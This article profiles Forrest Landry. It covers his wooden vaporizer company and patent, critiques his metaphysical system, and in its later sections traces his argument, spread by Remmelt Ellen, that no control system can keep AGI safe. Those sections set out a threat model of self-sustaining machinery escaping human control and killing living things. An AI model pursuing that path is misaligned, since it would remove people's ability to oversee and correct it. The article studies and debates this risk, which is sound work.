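# Forrest Landry: engineer, independent philosopher and critic of AGI

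## Software, woodworking and the Magic-Flight company

Forrest Landry is an American software engineer, woodworker and entrepreneur who also writes philosophy outside the universities. He founded Magic-Flight (also written Magic Flight), a San Diego company that makes a small wooden vaporizer. He also wrote *An Immanent Metaphysics*, which sets out a philosophical system that starts from the relation between self and reality. People concerned with artificial intelligence know him for arguing that artificial general intelligence (AGI) cannot be made safe, even in principle, and should not be built. AGI is AI that can act across many domains, as a human can, unlike narrow AI, which works within one.

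Landry set out that case in spring 2023 in two long episodes of The Jim Rutt Show. Rutt recorded the first (*Transcript of EP 181*) on the day OpenAI released its GPT-4 paper, and said in his introduction that Landry was appearing for at least the sixth time. The second, *EP 183 Forrest Landry Part 2* (2023), came out in April, and its programme notes still listed him as founder and chief executive of Magic-Flight.

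Most public information about Landry's earlier career comes from him. In an interview with the cannabis-business site Cashinbis, *Forrest Landry*, he described himself as a third-generation master woodworker. His grandfather was a master tradesman, and his father ran a one-man workshop attached to the family home, where Landry learned to handle materials and saw how a sole proprietor deals with customers. He grew up in rural Maine, according to the Mormon Transhumanist Association's biographical page, *Forrest Landry*.

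He then worked in software on the East Coast as an engineer and systems architect, including at several start-ups where, by his own account, he learned how to negotiate a contract and how a young company runs. He named no employers and gave no dates in the interview. He also spent much of his twenties and thirties on research in metaphysics, which he later called the core practice behind Magic-Flight's success.

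### The federal projects

The claim that Landry built software for the US government matters more than the rest of his résumé because it bears on how much experience with large systems informs his later arguments. The earliest report of it is from 2014, when David Wagner, a reporter for the San Diego public radio station KPBS, wrote in KNPR's *San Diego Startups Giving Marijuana A Makeover* that Landry used to build search engines for DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. The claim takes up one sentence in a passage about the serious backgrounds of people entering the cannabis trade. Wagner did not say how he knew, and the most likely source is Landry himself.

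Later biographies have a longer list. The notes to The Jim Rutt Show's *EP96 Forrest Landry on Immanent Metaphysics* mention classified and unclassified systems, including "various FBI investigative projects", TSC, IDW, DARPA and the congressional records system of the Library of Congress. The April 2023 notes repeat the passage almost word for word. The Mormon Transhumanist Association page has a shorter, similarly worded version that mentions the FBI, DARPA and the Library of Congress. The three pages are so alike that they amount to one source, which reads like a speaker's biography that Landry supplied.

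The abbreviations fit real programmes. TSC is probably the Terrorist Screening Center, which the FBI runs, and IDW is almost certainly the FBI's Investigative Data Warehouse. According to a history that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, compiled from official documents (EFF, 2009), the FBI began spending money on the warehouse in fiscal year 2002 and completed it in 2005. The contractors included Science Applications International Corporation, Convera and Chiliad. Agents called it an "uber-Google", and a specialist in search engines could well have worked on such a system. However, EFF's account does not name Landry, and web searches turn up no independent record of his part in this or any other federal project. The lack of a record is weak evidence either way, since engineers on classified contracts are seldom named in public.

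### From a hobby to a company

Landry changed careers when he moved to California. He told a columnist for the San Francisco Bay Guardian that he had been thinking about what sort of community he wanted in his life. In the Cashinbis interview, he said he had worked mostly among engineers and wanted more engagement from the people around him, so he showed his hobbies to friends, one at a time, to see which hobby caught on. To his surprise, a vaporizer he had been tinkering with for years did.

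In its own history, Magic Flight instead traces the device to a friend with lung trouble, for whom Landry wanted to make something hand-held that gave off no smoke. Both versions may be true, since the hobby could have begun with the friend. The product, the Launch Box, went on sale in 2009.

### How the Launch Box works

A vaporizer heats plant material enough to release its active compounds as vapour without burning it. The user inhales the vapour and avoids most of the tar and carbon monoxide that burning produces. Many earlier devices put a wall of glass or metal between the heat source and the herb, so the user had to heat the whole vessel first. Landry's idea was to place the herb directly on the heating element, as he described in his patent *Aromatic vaporizer*, published on Google Patents.

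That element is a piece of fine metal mesh, which the maker folds into a small trough and sets in a chamber drilled into a block of wood. Two thick metal rods run from the mesh to a second hole, in the side of the block, which holds the battery. When the user pushes the battery in, it touches both rods and closes the circuit. Current flows along one rod, through the mesh and back along the other. A conductor gives off heat at a rate equal to the square of the current times its resistance (*P* = *I*²*R*). The same current passes through every part of this loop, so most of the heat appears in the thin wires of the mesh, which have more resistance than the thick rods.

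The design calls for high current at low voltage. A rechargeable AA cell supplies only about 1.2 volts, and power is voltage times current, so ten watts, for instance, would take more than eight amperes. Landry gave safety as the reason for the low voltage, since a user who touches the live mesh gets no dangerous shock. The mesh in the finished product is stainless steel, though the patent also covers copper, nickel, iron and their alloys. It has between 90 and 900 openings per inch, so the wires are roughly 0.28 to 0.028 millimetres apart, centre to centre. The mesh also works as a filter and keeps the ground herb from falling through.

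Landry gave two reasons for using mesh instead of a thin metal plate, which would also carry current and hold the herb. One is speed. The time an element needs to reach a given temperature is roughly its thermal mass times the rise in temperature, divided by the power. A mesh contains far less metal than a plate of the same area, so it heats and cools quickly. Magic Flight says it reaches 380 to 420°F (about 193 to 216°C) in three to five seconds.

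The other reason is that vapour cannot pass through a solid plate, and the layer touching the metal hardly moves. That layer keeps absorbing heat while vapour a little further away drifts off, so some of the vapour overheats and breaks down, which wastes it and spoils the taste. With a mesh, vapour can escape from the hot wires in every direction, and the herb heats more evenly. The trough's sloping walls also help by warming the herb from the sides as well as from below. A plastic lid over the chamber limits the supply of oxygen, which makes burning even less likely.

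The physics is sound in principle, but Landry's description includes no measurements of temperature, efficiency or vapour chemistry. The basic design also has no thermostat, so whether the herb stays below its burning point depends on the battery's charge and how long the user holds the battery in place.

Landry filed a provisional application on 22 June 2009, which set the priority date, and the full application on 15 February 2010. The US patent office granted patent number 8,488,952 on 16 July 2013. Trea's *Forrest Landry*, a patent database page, lists one more patent under his name, number 9,572,371, granted on 21 February 2017 for a "laser light device". The patent office had classed its application under tobacco and smokers' requisites, which suggests that the device was also meant for smokers or vaporizer users.

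### Growth, law and reviews

In *Magic Flight is revolutionising the weed equipment market with wooden products made*, a feature for the *Independent*, Hooton (2015) reported that the firm had grown in five years from one man in a garage to an international company. It was among the fastest-growing in San Diego, and nearly every American shop for cannabis equipment sold the Launch Box. The range also included water filters, bellows and the Muad-Dib, a version of the Launch Box for cannabis concentrates. Hooton gave no sales or staff figures and quoted only Magic-Flight's head of sales. But Wagner, who did not share Hooton's enthusiasm for the product, also called the company one of the most successful of its kind in the city, so the growth was real, though nobody has measured it. The back of each box is engraved with a maxim on love and choice, and in *Forrest Landry*, a research profile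 at the Ronin Institute, Landry treats the venture as a partial test of ideas about how product design changes culture.

Landry could not tell customers what the Launch Box was for. In 2014 two US states had fully legalised marijuana, but federal law still banned it, along with the sale of equipment for using it. Wagner explained that if Landry had advertised the Launch Box as a cannabis device, he would have been declaring it drug paraphernalia and risked having the Drug Enforcement Administration close the company. "Obviously we can't make very many claims," Landry told him. Another San Diego founder in the same report, Daniel Yazbeck, talked freely about cannabis because his company sold a sensor for analysing the plant, not a device for inhaling it, and his lawyers had advised that the paraphernalia laws did not cover the sensor.

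So Magic-Flight sold a vaporizer for "herbs". The description in the patent doesn't mention cannabis either. Its examples are tobacco and asthma remedies, and the patent is classified under disinfecting and deodorising air. Landry was less careful in the Bay Guardian column, which appeared under a cannabis heading and described the company's plans, including herbal blends that customers could vaporize alone or with cannabis. Magic-Flight has since dropped the euphemism and writes openly about cannabinoids, the active compounds in cannabis.

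Reviewers disagreed about the device, mostly over how much they minded its simplicity. The Bay Guardian columnist called it a thing of beauty and liked that it was silent and needed no wall socket. Cool Hunting's design review, *Magic-Flight Launch Box*, was nearly as favorable. It noted that heating by direct contact is generally thought less efficient than heating with hot air, but found that the Launch Box worked well, with a slight learning curve.

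Gizmodo's *Magic-Flight Launchbox Review* was the harshest. The reviewer found the box effective and said it needed little herb, but objected to paying $88 for what looked like about $5 worth of parts. The technical complaints are more serious. The batteries shorted easily and needed rubber caps whenever they were out of the box, and users couldn't tell how hot the screen was until they saw smoke. Smoke means the herb is burning, which a vaporizer is meant to prevent. Magic-Flight now sells two power supplies with temperature control, which deal with this problem but make the device less simple to use.

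### Was it the first portable vaporizer?

The Mormon Transhumanist Association's page wrongly credits Magic-Flight with "introducing the portable vaporizer". The company comes close to the same claim when it writes, also wrongly, that the only options in the mid-2000s were big tabletop machines that needed a power outlet.

The patent is evidence against them. It cites earlier inventions including William McCormick's 1938 apparatus for producing and inhaling tobacco fumes, Peter Choporis's 1977 "portable conditioned air breathing pipe" and two devices by Robert Burruss, from 1979 and 1981, for inhaling plant compounds without combustion. Electric heating was not new either, since the tobacco company Philip Morris had patented heaters for an "electrical smoking article" in the 1990s. People were also already selling portable vaporizers. The cannabis activist Eagle Bill Amato, who died in 2005,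 had popularised one called the Shake & Vape. Cool Hunting's reviewer contrasted the Launch Box with the many portable models that ran on butane, and *Magic Flight Launch Box Review*, from the enthusiast site 420 Vape Zone, recalls that in 2009 butane seemed the only way to make a vaporizer that truly fitted in a pocket.

Landry's narrower contribution was a pocket-sized vaporizer that ran on a standard-size battery, needed no flame, heated up in seconds and cost around $100, when most affordable portables were poor. The 420 Vape Zone reviewer no longer recommends the Launch Box, because better devices now exist, but still gives it a place in the history of the field. The cannabis magazine High Times (2017) ranked it among the best vaporizers of that year and described it as "many people's first portable vaporizer", a more modest and better supported claim than the company's.

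## An Immanent Metaphysics: its concepts, axioms and ethics

Landry worked out most of his philosophy long before he sold vaporizers or argued against AGI. On The Jim Rutt Show's *EP134 Forrest Landry on Non-Relative Ethics* (2021), he said he had written his text on ethics thirty years earlier, so around 1991. According to *An Immanent Metaphysics*, Civilization Emerging's page introducing the book, he wrote his metaphysical titles before he invented the Launch Box, which went on sale in 2009. Neither Civilization Emerging nor the Ronin Institute, where Landry is a research scholar, gives a year for the books' publication in print.

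Landry published three books on the subject, according to reach.dog's shop listing for *A Tiny Book of Collected Wisdom*, a collection of his aphorisms. Civilization Emerging suggests starting with the aphorisms and *The Effective Choice*, and recommends *An Immanent Metaphysics*, the last and most scholarly book, to advanced students. *The Effective Choice*, which Landry calls the second volume, contains his definition of the self.

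The web edition is newer than the printed book. *Updates to Landry's Work on Metaphysics*, an undated Ronin Institute post, labels the book version 2.0 and the later online material version 3. Landry kept the formal statement of the axioms almost unchanged, but rewrote several essays as dialogues and turned the book's aphorisms into a glossary. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 96*, Rutt says he compared the two versions before recording and found the web edition more readable and further along. Landry recommended it too.

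### Self and reality

Landry defines metaphysics as an inquiry into the relation between self and reality, or between the subjective and the objective. He says earlier metaphysicians asked what exists and how we know it, though most philosophers leave the second question to a separate field, epistemology. Landry instead asks about the connection between the knower and the known, which he treats as a category separate from both and more basic than either.

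Landry argues that to establish that a thing exists, someone has to perceive it or otherwise interact with it. Since nobody can prove that the thing was there before the perception, he concludes that interaction is more fundamental than existence. Rutt found this argument tortured. He said that the moon was there before anyone looked at it, and that people have learned more about it step by step, with telescopes and then by bringing pieces of it back. Landry conceded that assuming things exist before anyone observes them is a useful working rule for large objects, but said that until someone checks, it can be unclear whether something as small as a particle is there at all.

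The argument shows at most that perception comes first in the order of knowing. A detective learns about the burglar from the broken window, even though the burglar was there before it broke.

Landry also separates three claims that philosophers often conflate: that something exists, that it is real and that it is objective. He told Rutt that some things are real without existing and others are objective without existing, though he gave no examples. In his usage, the objective is the perceived side of the relation, existence is what an interaction can confirm, and "real" applies primarily to the interaction itself. He differs here from Kant, who on Landry's reading took the perceived thing as real and concluded that perception could never fully reveal it. Landry accepts that limit, but it matters less to him because he starts from the act of perceiving.

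The self, in this system, is the product of all the choices a person has made and all the choices the person could make. Landry means "product" almost literally:

*self* = (sum of past choices) × (sum of possible future choices)

A mathematician might read this as a product space, in which every point pairs something done with something still possible. Landry describes it more plainly as memory together with capability. He gives no unit for a choice, so nobody could calculate anything with the formula.

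The definition also looks circular, since "the choices you have made" already mentions you. Landry avoids the circularity by saying that choice has a self, rather than a self having choices. On his view, a self is what appears when choices keep occurring together. A rock would have no self, while a deer, to use Rutt's example, presumably would. But Landry still needs a rule for which choices belong to one self and which to another.

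### The modalities and the axioms

The largest claim in *An Immanent Metaphysics* is that every field of thought, or domain, rests on exactly three basic concepts. Landry writes that this "is known to be true for all domains". The concepts always play the same three roles, which he calls modalities: the immanent, the omniscient and the transcendent.

Landry described the roles on The Jim Rutt Show's *EP109 Forrest Landry on Immanent Metaphysics* (2021). According to an automatic summary on the site TubeGraph, the immanent concept is a direct, first-person process, and often the relation between the other two concepts. The omniscient concept is what someone sees from outside, such as a fixed pattern or a theory. The transcendent concept is one step further removed, and either crosses from one context into another or refers to something nobody can measure.

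Three axioms then describe how the roles fit together:

- Axiom I: The immanent is more basic than either of the other two. Landry calls those two "conjugate", which seems to mean that they are reciprocal counterparts.
- Axiom II: There must be a class of the transcendent before there is an instance of the immanent, a class of the immanent before an instance of the omniscient, and a class of the omniscient before an instance of the transcendent. By "class" Landry means a general whole or context, and by "instance" a specific part or content.
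- Axiom III: The three are "distinct, inseparable, and non-interchangeable".

The concepts are easiest to apply to perception. Perceiving is immanent, the perceived is omniscient and the perceiver is transcendent. When a woman looks at a tree, her seeing is, under Axiom I, more basic than either her or the tree, because people know of a viewer and a thing viewed only through the seeing. The viewer and the thing viewed are counterparts, since each requires the other.

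Axiom II is the hardest to apply. On one reading, beings who can see must exist before this particular glance can happen, seeing must exist before this tree can be seen, and a world of visible things must exist before this particular viewer can come about, since eyes would not have evolved in the dark. The order is circular, but not viciously so, because each step goes from something general to something particular.

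Axiom III rules out merging the three or swapping their roles. Landry gives the example of watching someone look at a painting. The observer sees the person's body but not the act of looking, because perception reveals only what is perceived.

He adds a parallel triple of change (immanent), causation (omniscient) and choice (transcendent). The relation between self and world appears as change, the objective side works by causation, and the subjective side works by choice. Change is then the basic concept, and causation and choice have equal standing. Axiom II would require a general capacity to choose before any particular change, change in general before any particular cause and effect, and a causal order before any particular choice. The last requirement is plausible, since nobody could choose anything if actions had no regular effects.

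Axiom III matters most here, because it means that nobody can accept causation and reject choice. A determinist will not accept this. When a rock rolls downhill, gravity causes a change without anyone choosing anything. Landry himself put choice in the triple, so he needs some other reason to believe that it is as basic as causation.

TubeGraph's summary lists six triples with their roles:

| Domain | Immanent | Omniscient | Transcendent |
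|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | perceiving | perceived | perceiver |
| The "real" | change | causation | choice |
| The universe | interaction | existence | creation |
| Language | statement | syntax | semantics |
| Grammatical person | first | third | second |
| Experience | time | space | possibility |

### From choice to ethics

Landry treats ethics as the study of what makes a choice good, regardless of who makes it or where. He contrasts it with moral codes, which are like the rules of a particular game and may suit a sports team but not a family. He calls his ethics non-relativistic because its principles don't depend on the situation or the chooser, and he would expect them to hold even for aliens in another universe. The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 134* contains a rough version of his reasoning.

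It begins with the idea of an effective choice, which changes something and also preserves or widens the capacity to choose again, the way a good pool shot sets up the next one. Rutt compared this to what economists call optionality, and Landry agreed.

He then treats each choice as a message that passes from the self to the world through a channel. To increase potential and integrity together, people should maximise the channel's symmetry and continuity. Symmetry means that the message received matches the message sent, and continuity means that the flow has no abrupt jumps. For example, continuity would break if two people were exchanging messages on paper aeroplanes and one suddenly fired a message written on a bullet, which the other would be unlikely to catch.

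Symmetry and continuity compete, because a perfectly smooth channel would carry no signal. No fixed set of rules can therefore be right for all time, and people have to work out case by case how the principles apply. Landry's incommensuration theorem also concerns these two properties. He regards it as one of the system's most useful results and applies it to the failure to reconcile quantum mechanics with general relativity.

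Some of the practical advice is sensible. Landry holds that in a good conversation, each person grants the other the right to speak, to be understood and to know that they have been understood. But a reader could accept this advice without accepting any metaphysics.

The argument is weakest where it moves from effective to good. Rutt asked about a perfectly consistent sociopath whom he would still not want in his community. Landry answered that evolution may keep such people because they help a group survive a war, that communities might still need barriers against them, and that his individual and collective responses might differ. This explains why sociopaths exist and how to live with them, but not why their choices are wrong, which an ethics of effective choice has to explain. Landry also maintains that it is unethical to label others unethical, since nobody can see the inside of another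 person's choice, although he allows a strong nudge.

The original text condemned black-and-white moral systems outright, but by 2021 Landry thought that too harsh and saw the value of well-made legal codes. He also told Rutt that the text did not try to prove its principles, and that other work, part of it still unpublished, did that.

Civilization Emerging describes the maxim on the back of the Launch Box, "Love is That Which Enables Choice", as the distillation of the whole system, but shows no derivation. Landry did not mention it in the episode on ethics. The likely link is that good choices widen the capacity to choose, and love is whatever moves people to widen it for themselves and others. But this defines love without deriving the maxim from the axioms, and the definition is loose, since money and sleep also enable choice. The Mormon Transhumanist Association also attributes to Landry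 the claims that love is stronger than fear and that people should always choose on the basis of love, but neither follows from the maxim alone.

### Are the matches derived or chosen?

Landry presents the matches between domains as discoveries. His best argument starts from Descartes, who looked for something he could not doubt and found his own thinking. Landry adds that whatever belongs to every act of doubting is also beyond doubt, because the doubter has to use it. For example, someone who doubts the difference between true and false already relies on that difference. Doubting is a process, so whatever is essential to any process is equally beyond doubt, and the axioms are supposed to describe these essentials.

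The point about doubt is a good one, but it shows only that a doubter cannot avoid certain concepts, not that there are exactly three of them. Landry's count also varies. In Episode 96 he divided process into six parts (pattern and space, force and time, probability and possibility) and comparison into another six (subject and object, sameness and difference, content and context). He can reconcile six with three by counting pairs, but then the number depends on what he decides to count as one concept.

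Some triples also satisfy Axiom III by construction. Any two contrasting things, such as a buyer and a seller, form such a triple with the relation between them, because the three concepts are distinct, make no sense apart and are not interchangeable. Perceiver, perceived and perceiving have this form. Music would be a better test. TubeGraph's summary lists its three concepts as intensity, pattern and tonality, and none of them is obviously the relation between the other two. The summary does not assign them roles.

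Landry's account of value, purpose and meaning shows how much choice there is in where to locate each concept. He explained it to Rutt using the example of a toaster. Its purpose comes from outside, from whoever uses it to make toast or prop a door open. Its value lies within it, in its metal, and would be high if the metal were gold. Its meaning lies in the relation, as when someone uses it to make a partner breakfast in bed. But gold is expensive because it is scarce and people want it, so value could equally be placed outside the toaster or in the relation.

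A domain with two or four basic concepts would refute the claim, provided that Landry could not disqualify it. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 128*, he defined a domain as something that no other domain contains. Rutt objected that baseball belongs within team sports. Landry replied that only the label "baseball" belongs there, and that the label refers to the domain but does not include its bats and balls. Rutt followed this but soon admitted that his grasp of the definition was still fuzzy. Under such a definition, a critic could never be sure of having found a counterexample.

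A fairer test would be for Landry to write down his rules for assigning the roles, give two people the basic concepts of domains he has never discussed, and have them assign the roles separately. Three concepts can fill three roles in six ways, so two people who guessed would agree on one domain about one time in six, and on all of five domains about once in 7,800 attempts. Close agreement would be impressive. But the rules would have to be fixed, and deeplizard's *Immanent Metaphysics*, a flash-card app for learning the triples, comes with a warning that some correspondences depend on context and will shift.

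Landry prefers to judge a metaphysics by its "reifying power", meaning how far it turns vague ideas into clear ones. He suggests testing this by rewriting a body of literature with a clarified concept and asking the original writers and their readers whether they now understand it better. He said in Episode 96 that he had run private experiments of this kind for almost thirty years, and that his system had by far the strongest reifying power anyone had observed. He did not name the texts, give any numbers or report the readers' verdicts. Even a good result would show only that the concepts help people understand one another, not that the metaphysics is true, because a false theory can also be very clear.

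### Rutt's doubts and the system's reception

Rutt, who has little patience with metaphysics, called Landry's work a serious attempt at it. But he regards the search for firm foundations as an ailment of philosophers and suspects that they are impossible, useless or both. Because nobody can disprove that the universe began five seconds ago with everyone's memories in place, he would rather ask what is useful.

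Landry replied by distinguishing validity from soundness. Validity means proof within a system, as in geometry. By soundness he means how well the concepts of one domain fit another, as when an engineer's equations match a steam engine. (Logicians call an argument sound if it is valid and its premises are true.) He is more interested in soundness, and he accepts that nobody can prove it. This satisfied Rutt, who saw that soundness in this sense came close to usefulness. It is also a weaker claim than the book's, since Landry wrote that his scheme holds for all domains, and a scheme that is merely useful may have exceptions.

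Rutt also warned that a philosopher who builds on one interpretation of quantum mechanics is relying on taste. There are a dozen or more interpretations, which disagree over whether observers, measurement or even probability is fundamental, and no experiment has told them apart. Landry admitted that he leans towards interpretations that focus on measurement, but said that his system does not depend on any of them. He sees metaphysics as a way to clarify concepts so that scientists can ask better questions. His example was entanglement, in which measurements on distant particles are correlated. He said that causation cannot travel faster than light, but that a correspondence between two things does not have to travel at all. Rutt agreed that this was compatible with both sides of the argument over locality.

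The reply works for locality but not for chance. Landry's idea of choice needs an open future, and when he discussed ethics he cited quantum mechanics as a sign that the laws of nature are indeterministic. But Rutt had already pointed out that some interpretations of quantum mechanics are completely deterministic. If one of them is correct, Landry loses his best outside support for treating choice as basic.

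They also differed over the mind. Rutt follows the philosopher John Searle in comparing consciousness to digestion, a biological process that uses energy and so presumably has a function. Landry did not dispute the biology, but argued that even a complete account of the brain would not explain why this moment is the present one, or why nobody can remember tomorrow's lottery numbers. Those are real puzzles about time, but they are not quite the hard problem of consciousness, which philosophers usually take to be the question of why brain activity comes with any experience at all.

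No academic philosopher is known to have reviewed or discussed the system, though a thorough search of the journals might find one who has. The Ronin Institute published Landry's updates with a note that they did not necessarily reflect its views. Most interest has come from outside philosophy departments, from people such as Rutt and from the Mormon Transhumanist Association, which considers Landry's trust in both feeling and formal reasoning close to its own theology.

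## How Landry came to AI risk and worked with Remmelt Ellen

Landry came to AI through an interest in how tools affect the people who use them. In his research statement for the Ronin Institute, he names three subjects: how the design of products and systems changes culture and ecology, where the organic meets the inorganic, and how people could govern themselves better. He argues that products such as Apple's and Google's have shaped recent history at least as much as wars and diseases, and that inventions outlast nations. He concludes that careful design is at least as effective a way to change society as politics, and that someone has to work out which things people ought to make.

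The statement is undated but probably predates most of Landry's writing on AI, because he mentions AI only once, in brackets. He lists it there, next to the hard problem of consciousness, among the risks that better models of complex systems would help people assess.

Remmelt Ellen, an AI safety organiser who became Landry's main interpreter, has described a more direct route. In a comment from about spring 2025 or later, Ellen wrote that Landry had spent years trying to build a non-relativistic ethics into machines, and stopped when he found that nobody could implement it. By this account, Landry turned against AGI after failing to make it safe, but Ellen gives no dates and doesn't describe what Landry tried.

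### The company as an experiment

In the Ronin statement, Landry calls Magic-Flight "partial validation" of his ideas about design, because he could clearly trace shifts in how the market defined itself to particular features of the product.

A venture like this can show that a designer with unusual ideas can sell a product and that buyers respond to it. It could show more if Landry had written down beforehand which feature would cause which change, but the statement contains no such predictions and no data.

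One company's experience cannot show that the design caused the shift. Magic-Flight grew while American states were legalising marijuana and other firms were bringing out portable vaporizers, so buyers' expectations might have changed without the Launch Box. To separate these causes, Landry would have needed a comparison, such as selling two versions of the box in similar cities. Even a clear result would concern shopping habits over a few years and have no bearing on his later claims about what machines will do to all life over centuries.

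### Schmachtenberger, Rutt and the turn to AI

Several people also connect Landry with Daniel Schmachtenberger, a social philosopher who leads strategy at the Consilience Project. In *About the Project*, the organisation uses the term "metacrisis" for today's ecological, geopolitical and technological problems together with the dynamics that produce them. The project was new in April 2021, when Schmachtenberger discussed it on The Jim Rutt Show's *Currents 030*.

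How much Landry contributed is unclear. According to the Mormon Transhumanist Association, he collaborated with the project on sensemaking, governance and existential risk. The host of Accidental Gods' *Episode #87 Meeting the World unmasked* said that, as they understood it, Landry had "fed deeply" into Schmachtenberger's work. Neither source names a text he worked on or a position he held.

The talks with Rutt are a better record of how his public subjects changed. The programme notes for *EP31 Forrest Landry on Building our Future*, an episode of The Jim Rutt Show, list Magic-Flight, ethics, collective intelligence, the collapse of civilisations and the Fermi paradox (the puzzle of why humans have seen no sign of aliens), but do not mention AI. The episodes on metaphysics and ethics followed, then one on how groups of up to 15 people can organise complex projects.

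Rutt and Landry recorded their first AI episode of The Jim Rutt Show on 14 March 2023. Rutt had spent the previous days reading Landry's work on the subject, which he described as voluminous, so Landry had been writing about AI for some time. In the episode, Landry paired AGI with APS, or advanced planning systems, a term that was new to Rutt. Landry explained APS as AI that helps people make plans and strategies in a complex world. He called AGI the final ecological hazard, which fits the concern with ecology in his Ronin statement. When Rutt raised combining neural networks with symbolic methods, Landry said he had opinions but would rather not share them, in case they helped someone build AGI.

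They recorded again 17 days later. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 183*, Rutt proposes three groups of AI risk. The first is that a machine far smarter than people kills them. The second is that people use narrow AI to do harm, such as running a police state or writing irresistible advertisements. The third is that AI speeds up the destructive competition that already traps companies and states, which Rutt connects with the metacrisis.

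Landry grouped that last risk with the harms people do to one another. He put substrate-needs convergence third. This is his claim that selection among the parts of self-sustaining machinery drives the machinery towards conditions that kill living things. By 2023, his case against AGI went beyond the criticism of modern civilisation that he and Rutt had been discussing for years.

### Ellen reads a draft

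Ellen encountered the argument before Rutt's listeners did. He is program coordinator of AI Safety Camp, which brings people together for research projects on AI safety, according to his profile on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good as effectively as possible. He described how he was introduced to Landry's work in a post there, probably at the end of 2022. He dated events only by how many months earlier they had happened, so the dates that follow are approximate.

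In the second half of 2021, a mutual contact passed Ellen a draft by Landry, whom few people in AI safety had heard of. Ellen disliked its ambiguous prose and Landry's confidence. He also saw no call to action, and wondered what anyone could do if the conclusion were right. But he could not dismiss some of the points. He was busy and set the draft aside until the contact, who had doubts too, urged him to summarise the argument for LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish.

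Ellen had recently listed six blind spots that he thought his community shared. While drafting the summary, he decided that Landry's arguments fell under all six. Landry sent comments, which raised further questions, and in early 2022 the two spoke for three hours. Landry expected to prepare Ellen for common counter-arguments so that he could persuade others. Ellen replied that his job was to find out whether the argument made sense. He found some of the answers clear, but others sounded like "word salad", with terms that Landry seemed to define by each other. Landry set many of Ellen's questions aside as tangents.

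Ellen kept going for months and came to think that Landry's way of defining concepts was sensible and had only seemed odd because it was new to him. He then began explaining the argument to researchers who were as impatient as he had been.

Ellen's candour about the first call makes his story believable, though it also suits his purpose, since hearing from a doubter who came round encourages readers to be patient. But his account isn't an independent check on the argument, because he learned the terms and the reasoning from Landry himself. By his own count, Ellen wrote seven summaries, each of which needed long one-to-one clarification before even a few patient readers could follow it. If a text works only when its author or his student is there to explain it, outsiders have trouble telling whether the argument or the conversation convinced people.

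### Who wrote what

Landry wrote the underlying argument in drafts, research notes and question-and-answer pages on his own website. He wrote one of these notes after a physicist insisted that very good error-correcting code would solve the whole problem.

Ellen wrote most of the early versions for AI safety readers. The best known is his *The control problem: unsolved or unsolvable?* (2023), which he has long recommended as the place to start. In the comments, he credited Landry with all the technical argument and described his own part as translation. Landry, whom he calls his mentor, also gave feedback on the text.

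Ellen addresses his argument to the AI safety community. He compares researchers who look for a way to control AGI to the inventors who kept trying to build perpetual-motion machines. He also suggests that funders who have put tens of millions of dollars into making AI safe should spend a few million on finding out whether that is possible. The proposal is reasonable even to a reader who thinks Landry is probably wrong, because a sound impossibility result would prevent a great deal of wasted work.

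Later explainers tried to make the argument easier to approach. Will Petillo's *Substrate Needs Convergence*, a sequence of posts on the Alignment Forum, is for readers used to thinking about superintelligence in the terms of Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety research. Petillo limits the claim to AI systems comprehensive enough to form lasting, self-sufficient machine ecosystems. He calls it a theory, and asks readers to write down their objections after the opening summary, read the posts that build intuition, and then see which objections remain. Ellen recommended one of those posts, *Lenses of Control*, as the entry point because it was both concise and correct, which he called a difficult combination.

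On 9 November 2024, Ellen also posted a call to formalise mathematically the "hashiness model", which is a simplified model meant to show that no control system could keep AGI's effects within limits that people survive. According to Ellen, Anders Sandberg, who is known for his work on existential risk, worked on this with two mathematicians at AI Safety Camp. The project could help settle the dispute about clarity, since mathematicians can check a theorem without learning Landry's vocabulary, though they would still have to ask whether its assumptions fit real machines.

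### The dispute over proof

In October 2024, a commenter in the LessWrong discussion of Ellen's *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* wrote that the community regarded the arguments Ellen endorsed as crankery. He cited Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, who had read some of the material and concluded that "the entire scientific community would probably consider this writing to be crankery".

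The commenter mainly objected to the word "proof". In science, he argued, people must present their claims in a clear and standard form, because otherwise anyone could write something inscrutable and challenge others to refute it. Landry makes this worse by building on his own philosophy. A reader would have to master *An Immanent Metaphysics*, a 517-page book that uses "proof", "theorem" and "axiom" in unusual senses, to understand the work to Landry's satisfaction. The commenter had looked through a 134-page version and could make no sense of it. He had also read about 50 pages of articles on Landry's website and found them fairly coherent but oddly worded and far too confident.

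Ellen answered that he had never claimed a mathematical proof. Landry reasons in his own formal notation, and the two men now say "formal reasoning" instead of "proof" because readers took "proof" to mean mathematics. The short lines that the commenter had compared to a poem are meant to let readers check each part of a sentence separately.

Ellen also thinks readers fall back on familiar concepts and so miss the reasoning. In his view, Christiano focused on one statement of the conclusion, misread it and dismissed the whole project. Ellen wrote that nobody should expect the argument to feel familiar, because if it did, someone in the field would have found it in the past twenty years.

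That last point proves little. A failed argument would also have gone undiscovered for twenty years, and a wrong argument in a private vocabulary is just as hard to follow as a right one. Ellen is more convincing when he says that a reader's impression of crankiness is no substitute for finding the faulty step. The commenter accepted this and conceded that superficial observations could not show the work to be worthless. Ellen agreed that requiring researchers to learn Landry's whole framework would have been a serious warning sign, and that people like himself were responsible for translating it.

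Ellen was less consistent about authority. He objected to readers who relied on Christiano's standing, but asked why Sandberg would work with Landry if Landry were a crank. He also recommended Landry's metaphysics partly because Rutt, a sceptic, had read the book and taken it seriously. The commenter had a better answer on Sandberg. He expected the joint paper to prove something true, not to be crankery, but he thought its assumptions would be too strong for the result to have much bearing on AI.

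Some critics had engaged more closely with the argument. Ellen recalled a researcher who debated him and Landry in a shared document during the camp's sixth edition. The researcher believed that a superintelligence could control the evolutionary pressures on its own parts. He or she later also called Ellen a crank, so unfamiliarity cannot explain every rejection.

### Stop AI

The October argument began with Ellen's post *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, published on 14 October 2024. Ellen was one of the organisers of Stop AI, a group that activists formed in 2024 and that wants a permanent ban on AGI. Wikipedia's *Stop AI* places the group in Oakland, California. In the post, he explained its plan to block the entrance to OpenAI's office a week later. Members expected arrest and meant to plead necessity, the defence that someone broke the law to prevent a greater harm.

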